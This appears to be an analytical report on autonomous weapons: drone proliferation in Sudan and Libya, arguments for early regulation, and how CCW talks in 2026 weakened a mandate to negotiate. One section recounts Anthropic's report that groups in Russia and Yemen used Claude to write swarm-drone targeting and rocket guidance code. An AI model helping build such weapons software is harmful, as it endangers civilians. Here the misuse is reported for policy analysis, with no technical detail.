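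The paramilitaries probably got these drones ready-made rather than building them. Commonweal says both sides obtain cheap Chinese-made models. In July the army displayed captured drones that it said foreign countries had supplied to the paramilitaries, according to New Vision's *Drones behind nearly 75% of civilian deaths this year in Sudan war* (2026). The army has an interest in making that accusation, but if it is true, governments that arm their favoured side matter more to the spread of drones, at least in Sudan, than students with 3-D printers.

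None of this is evidence that armed groups have autonomous weapons. The UN release does not call the drones autonomous, and a piloted drone, or one flying to a fixed point on a map, could have carried out any of these strikes.

Libya may offer a closer case. In *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says, citing the UN, that Turkish-made Kargu drones reached non-state actors and were used there in 2020 despite an arms embargo. The Kargu reportedly has an "autonomous hit" capability, but a group can still steer such a drone by hand, and Russell doesn't say whether the fighters in Libya used the autonomous mode.

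Russell also explains why armed groups might want autonomy. It makes little difference in a small attack, because remotely piloted drones would do almost as well. In a large attack, a small group would soon run out of pilots, but it could launch as many autonomous drones as it could afford. He thinks that enough of them would be weapons of mass destruction. This doesn't contradict Kmentt, who is talking about how easy the weapons are to get, whereas Russell is talking about how many people a swarm could kill. If both are right, armed groups could easily get weapons capable of mass killing.

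### Attack software written with commercial AI

Turning a civilian drone into an autonomous weapon also requires software, and commercial AI models can now write much of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a group in Russia that was developing a swarm of small exploding drones. From mid-May the group used Anthropic's Claude models to write and test code that would let the drones coordinate, steer by camera and decide whether to attack, observe or return. The system could select targets, including people, and order a detonation without human approval. The developers used combat footage from Ukraine to teach it to tell friend from enemy.

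They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report that any drone flew with it. The company thinks they were probably freelancers who did both civilian and military work. It linked nine accounts to them, eight of which they had used only for ordinary jobs. The developers claimed to have money from Russia's defence ministry and from its Advanced Research Foundation, which The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) likens to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anthropic could not verify the claim. If it is true, they were working for a state, so the case is better evidence that small teams can attempt such weapons than that armed groups have them.

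Anthropic also found a "cell" in northern Yemen developing a guided rocket with a flight computer of the kind found in phones. It did not link the cell to any named organisation. The cell ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code and another checking it. A test launch apparently failed, and within hours the developers were asking Claude why. They had also built simulation software that would keep working after Anthropic banned them. The rocket was meant to home in on its target at the end of its flight, which does not mean it would have chosen the target.

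Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's work on such threats, said that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving drone or missile software, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Anthropic's account carries weight because the company could see what these users typed, but it also has a commercial interest in appearing capable and vigilant. Anthropic says the weapons developers already had relevant expertise and hardware. Claude made their work faster, but these cases don't show that it could turn a novice into a weapons designer. They still support Kmentt's expectation that costs will fall, because much of the difference between an ordinary drone and an autonomous one is programming.

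### What Kmentt would do about the spread

Kmentt told Tirone in 2024 that "classical" arms control fails for dual-use technologies. For example, a drone that needs a pilot today may choose its own targets after a software update, yet look exactly the same to an inspector. At the time, he suggested export controls and humanitarian law as remedies.

Export controls have often failed to stop restricted goods. The drone that struck Zaporizhzhia reportedly carried a computer whose manufacturer does not sell it in Russia. Anthropic describes a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who used Claude to find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European products, and to write enquiries that concealed who would use them. Each request looked like ordinary office work, which made the scheme hard to spot. Export controls can still make parts slower and more expensive to obtain.

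They may work better against finished weapons, which are harder to pass off as civilian goods. Türk has called for measures to stop the transfer of armed drones to both sides in Sudan, according to UN News' *Armed drones leading cause of civilian death in Sudan war* (2026). But the drones in Libya arrived despite an embargo. Humanitarian law already binds armed groups as well as states, but the UN says Sudan's fighters break it amid "pervasive impunity".

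In 2025 Kmentt wrote that controlling the spread would take "coordinated legal, political, and technical measures", but he didn't specify them. Russell is more specific about the technical measures. He sees no practical way to stop the code from spreading, so he would control the drones. Manufacturers would check their customers, limit where civilian drones can fly and build in switches to disable the drones. Makers of remotely piloted weapons would leave out any connection between the onboard computer and the firing circuit, so that new software alone could not make the weapon autonomous. A group that assembled its own drones could add that connection, so Russell also wants intelligence agencies to watch for anyone stockpiling parts or building an assembly line.

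## Why does Kmentt want rules before wide deployment, and is there still time?

Kmentt thinks governments will accept limits on autonomous weapons more readily before their armies depend on them. Earlier treaties partly support him. States have banned weapons after decades of use, but the strongest military powers stayed out of those bans. By his measure there is still some time, because autonomous weapons are not yet widely deployed. But states have missed the dates he and the UN set, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write an instrument that may not be binding.

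### The case for acting early

Kmentt doesn't explain why states would find it harder to reverse course once the weapons have spread. One possible reason is that armies that had bought thousands of autonomous drones and planned their defences around them would have something to lose from a ban, as would their suppliers. They would also have to trust their enemies to comply, even though new software could make a piloted drone autonomous. Governments that act early can avoid the first problem, but they would still have to trust their enemies.

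He relies instead on the "Oppenheimer moment", a parallel with the atomic scientists whose appeals for controls failed after 1945. Campaigners were still using the phrase in November 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots'* (2026).

The nuclear parallel shows what can happen when governments ignore warnings, but it is poor evidence that early talks succeed. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, when it alone had the bomb, and the Soviet Union opposed the plan. The two governments first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when each had thousands of warheads. Mistrust seems to have mattered more than timing, and Kmentt says geopolitical tension is obstructing the current talks.

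### What the two-tier rules would do

Kmentt wants a binding treaty based on the two-tier approach. It would require that people using the weapons that stay legal can understand them, predict what they will do, and limit where and for how long they operate.

Such limits would probably still allow a ship's gun that fires only at incoming missiles and that an officer can switch off, but would probably prohibit a drone that searches a town, attacks every person it detects and cannot be recalled.

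According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the expert group's draft rules of early September 2026 included limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The draft allowed only a human to change the weapon's targets or mission, and it required that someone be able to deactivate the weapon. Weapons that target people are one of Kmentt's main concerns, but the draft did not prohibit them. Human Rights Watch also wanted that prohibition but was willing to leave it to later negotiations.

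Kmentt argues that such rules would put armies at little disadvantage, and he points out that military interests have had a voice in the Geneva talks for more than ten years. In *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard lists several reasons why armies want autonomy. The weapons can keep working after they lose contact with their operators, they can make up for a shortage of soldiers, and cheap ones are expendable. But an army could have most of these benefits and still keep control by having a commander set a drone's area, targets and flight time before launch. It would then have to pass up any valuable target outside those limits.

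### The objections to a treaty

Several governments doubt that rules are worth much without the major military powers, fearing that such a treaty would bind only cautious states. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, South Korea stressed "the importance of bringing all major states into the process", according to the automated transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Japan and India also praised the CCW for including those powers.

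Kmentt answers that countries agree unanimously on few international issues, so governments that insist on unanimity guarantee a standstill and can then blame others for it. He also says that a government that waits for everyone is accepting weapons it believes would break the law, whether for itself or its adversaries. This is a good answer for weapons in the prohibited tier, because a state that obeys humanitarian law cannot use them anyway. It is weaker for the regulated ones, because a limit on area or duration could put an army that follows it at a disadvantage against one that doesn't.

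According to *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (Le Poidevin, 2026), Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. At the September meeting, Russia said it saw no "convincing arguments" for "preventive additional restrictions or prohibitions" and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States, less bluntly, asked the group to keep "elaborating and clarifying how IHL [international humanitarian law] rules apply" and described the extra time and expertise that states would need "to develop an instrument".

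Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, told Le Poidevin that other states see gaps in accountability for a machine's actions, because humanitarian law places duties on states and people, not on machines. Austria's delegation warned in September that "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Kmentt similarly says that clear rules would help commanders and companies.

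His replies to these two objections are in tension. If the treaty only repeats what the law already forbids, a law-abiding state loses nothing by joining, but the treaty changes little. The regulations would add more, because existing law requires feasible precautions but does not specify how large an area an autonomous weapon may search or for how long. But the regulations, unlike the prohibitions, could also put an army at a disadvantage.

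Supporters of autonomous weapons also expect them to make strikes more accurate. In September, Russia spoke of "big advantages" that could reduce the harm the weapons do. This is plausible in some cases. If jamming cuts the pilot's link, a drone that recognises a rocket launcher may still hit it, while a piloted drone might crash into a house. Kmentt doesn't address the claim directly. He warns of "potentially flawed confidence in technological solutions" and of biased training data, but neither point shows that the weapons would be less accurate than soldiers. The two-tier approach is a better answer to the objection, because it would let armies keep accurate weapons that they understand and can limit.

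Blanchard, who studies AI governance at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), says the "ban or bust" mentality in the debate gives states a false choice between a binding treaty and nothing. In private, governments are weighing how strict the rules should be, whether they should cover human rights and security, and whether treaties, political commitments or further dialogue would change behaviour most. Some think modest steps would use up the chance for real regulation. Others value even non-binding guidance, because states could build law on it later.

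Kmentt fits this description only partly, because he isn't asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons and Austria works through several forums. But he regards endless discussion without a binding result as a failure of political responsibility, and the incremental approach requires more patience than that view allows. Blanchard concedes that a franker debate might reveal more disagreement as well as more common ground.

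### What earlier treaties suggest about timing

Three earlier bans on conventional weapons, along with the nuclear treaty that Kmentt helped to create, provide a rough test of his claim.

| Weapon | Year of treaty | Use before the treaty | United States, Russia and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | 1995 | In development, no wide use | All joined |
| Antipersonnel landmines | 1997 | Decades of use in many wars | None joined |
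| Cluster munitions | 2008 | Decades of use in many wars | None joined |
| Nuclear weapons | 2017 | Two attacks in 1945, then decades of deployment | None joined |

The major powers joined only the early ban, which fits Kmentt's claim. But lasers built to blind people had a narrow use and limited military value, and the treaty still allowed armies to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs. Governments may have given up blinding lasers because they didn't much want them. Autonomy is useful in many kinds of weapon, so an early ban on it would be harder to get.

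The late bans also achieved a good deal. Parties to the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. Governments agreed to that treaty partly because mines had already killed and maimed so many civilians, and campaigners for an early ban have no such evidence. Wide use of a weapon can therefore make rules easier to agree on in one respect, but only after the weapon has done terrible harm.

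States can also abandon rules they have agreed to. Le Poidevin mentions that European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of threats from Russia. Some had been bound by the ban for more than a decade before deciding that they might need mines. An early treaty on autonomous weapons could lose members in the same way if a dangerous neighbour did not join.

Kmentt evidently sees some value in late rules, because he helped bring about the nuclear ban more than 70 years after Hiroshima. But that treaty binds none of the states that have nuclear weapons. If autonomous weapons become as important to armies as he expects, a late treaty on them could have the same weakness.

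### The expert group's report of September 2026

Kmentt wanted the expert group to finish by the end of 2025. In September 2025, Brazil, speaking for 42 states, said the group's draft was already a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later more than 70 states held that view, but the draft became weaker in the group's final week.

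On 3 September 2026 In den Bosch removed a paragraph because governments could not agree on whether to use "shall" or "should". According to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that some rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already have. Austria regretted losing the paragraph, which it said had dealt with "manufacturing and other issues", and called the remaining text "a minimum basis for us to move forward".

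More cuts followed before the group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version left out design and development, ethical considerations, and the requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also referred only to humanitarian law, while the draft had covered international law in general. Human Rights Watch says Russia and the United States were among the states that insisted on the changes.

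Several of these cuts affect Kmentt's main concerns. Without a reference to wider international law, for example, the text does little to address autonomous weapons used by police or border guards. The report keeps some of what he wanted, including calls for human control and judgement and for restrictions on weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In den Bosch said it also requires that people can understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect, which partly preserves the idea of predictability.

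The group also agreed for the first time on a working description of autonomous weapons, although it left states free to revise it. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, In den Bosch told delegates that the description depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of what its designers intended. It covers a system that itself determines which objects within a category to attack, but may not apply if soldiers have already picked out a particular enemy formation. On this reading, a drone that looks for anything resembling a fuel tank is an autonomous weapon, while one that follows a vehicle its pilot has marked probably isn't.

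Turkey accepted the report but said the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. Austria told the preparatory meeting the following week that the result was "quite below our expectations" and blamed last-minute changes by a few delegations. Austria still considered the text solid enough to negotiate from and said that another mandate only to discuss the issue would solve nothing.

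### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News. During the week, attention centred on a plan to negotiate a binding protocol, an additional treaty under the CCW, by 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that a clear majority supported the plan at first and that a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

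Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count from the middle of the conference. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, similarly puts the number in favour of binding rules at some 100 states and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. The size of the majority made little difference because the conference decides by consensus.

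The conference never formally adopted an agenda. Russia blocked it on the first day in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak, according to Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official quoted in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026). Russia had argued in September that regional organisations have no automatic right to take the floor, as the transcript in *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (United Nations, 2026) shows. Rauf also criticises the EU, which he says many delegations see as disruptive. Still, the episode fits Kmentt's earlier complaint about Russia's procedural tactics.

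Løvold's account of the closed meetings is the most detailed, though parts of it are second-hand and he works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. By Thursday evening, he writes, delegates had put alternatives beside the main terms, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". On Friday and into the night, supporters of a treaty gave up one phrase after another. The "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". Under the draft as it stood at about two in the morning, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".

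Russia still objected, and its head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years. Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided, confirmed in AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate". Løvold also blames the United States but gives far more detail about Russia's objections.

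Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement", though she acknowledged that people could view it favourably or unfavourably. The new mandate does go further than the previous one, which asked experts only for possible elements of an instrument, not the instrument itself. Thöni also expects the talks to establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate, so the two-tier approach may survive even though the mandate doesn't mention it.

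Løvold complains that the outcome gives Russia and the United States a veto over binding rules. They would also have had a veto under a mandate to "negotiate", because the CCW decides by consensus. But supporters of a binding treaty can no longer say that every party has accepted that goal, and an opponent can spend two years arguing for guidelines without departing from the mandate. The agreement resembles the middle course that Blanchard recommends, but states reached it by choosing vaguer words, without settling their differences.

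The reports by AFP, the Associated Press, Løvold and Deen do not quote Kmentt, who had called this conference "the critical moment".

### How much time is left?

The UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross had asked states to agree on rules by 2026. The Associated Press describes this as a deadline for starting negotiations, but states neither agreed on rules nor started negotiations in time. In den Bosch had warned in March that if states waited, "we will be overtaken by technological developments".

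Even if the new talks succeed, the rules will take time to enter into force. The blinding-laser protocol took almost three years after states adopted it, and the treaty banning nuclear weapons took three and a half. At that pace, an instrument adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in 2031 or 2032.

A treaty outside the CCW could be quicker. Canada called for a landmine treaty in October 1996, after talks in the CCW had produced only partial restrictions, and states signed the ban 14 months later. After states in the CCW failed to agree on negotiations over cluster munitions in 2006, Norway started the process that led to a ban. Supporters of rules on autonomous weapons could follow these examples or use the General Assembly, where no state has a veto.

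Løvold thinks they now have no other choice. Rauf says the most committed states are increasingly willing to leave the CCW, but he expects the decision to depend on what the 2027 and 2028 talks produce. Deen's article, published three days after the conference, describes a separate process as a possibility and doesn't report that anyone has started one.

Supporters of a treaty also disagree about whether to leave the CCW. In September, South Africa called for a clear mandate to negotiate but warned against moving the talks elsewhere, because it feared that competing forums would deepen the divisions. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW would need governments that share Kmentt's view that rules are worth having even without the major powers, and some governments that want binding rules may not share it.
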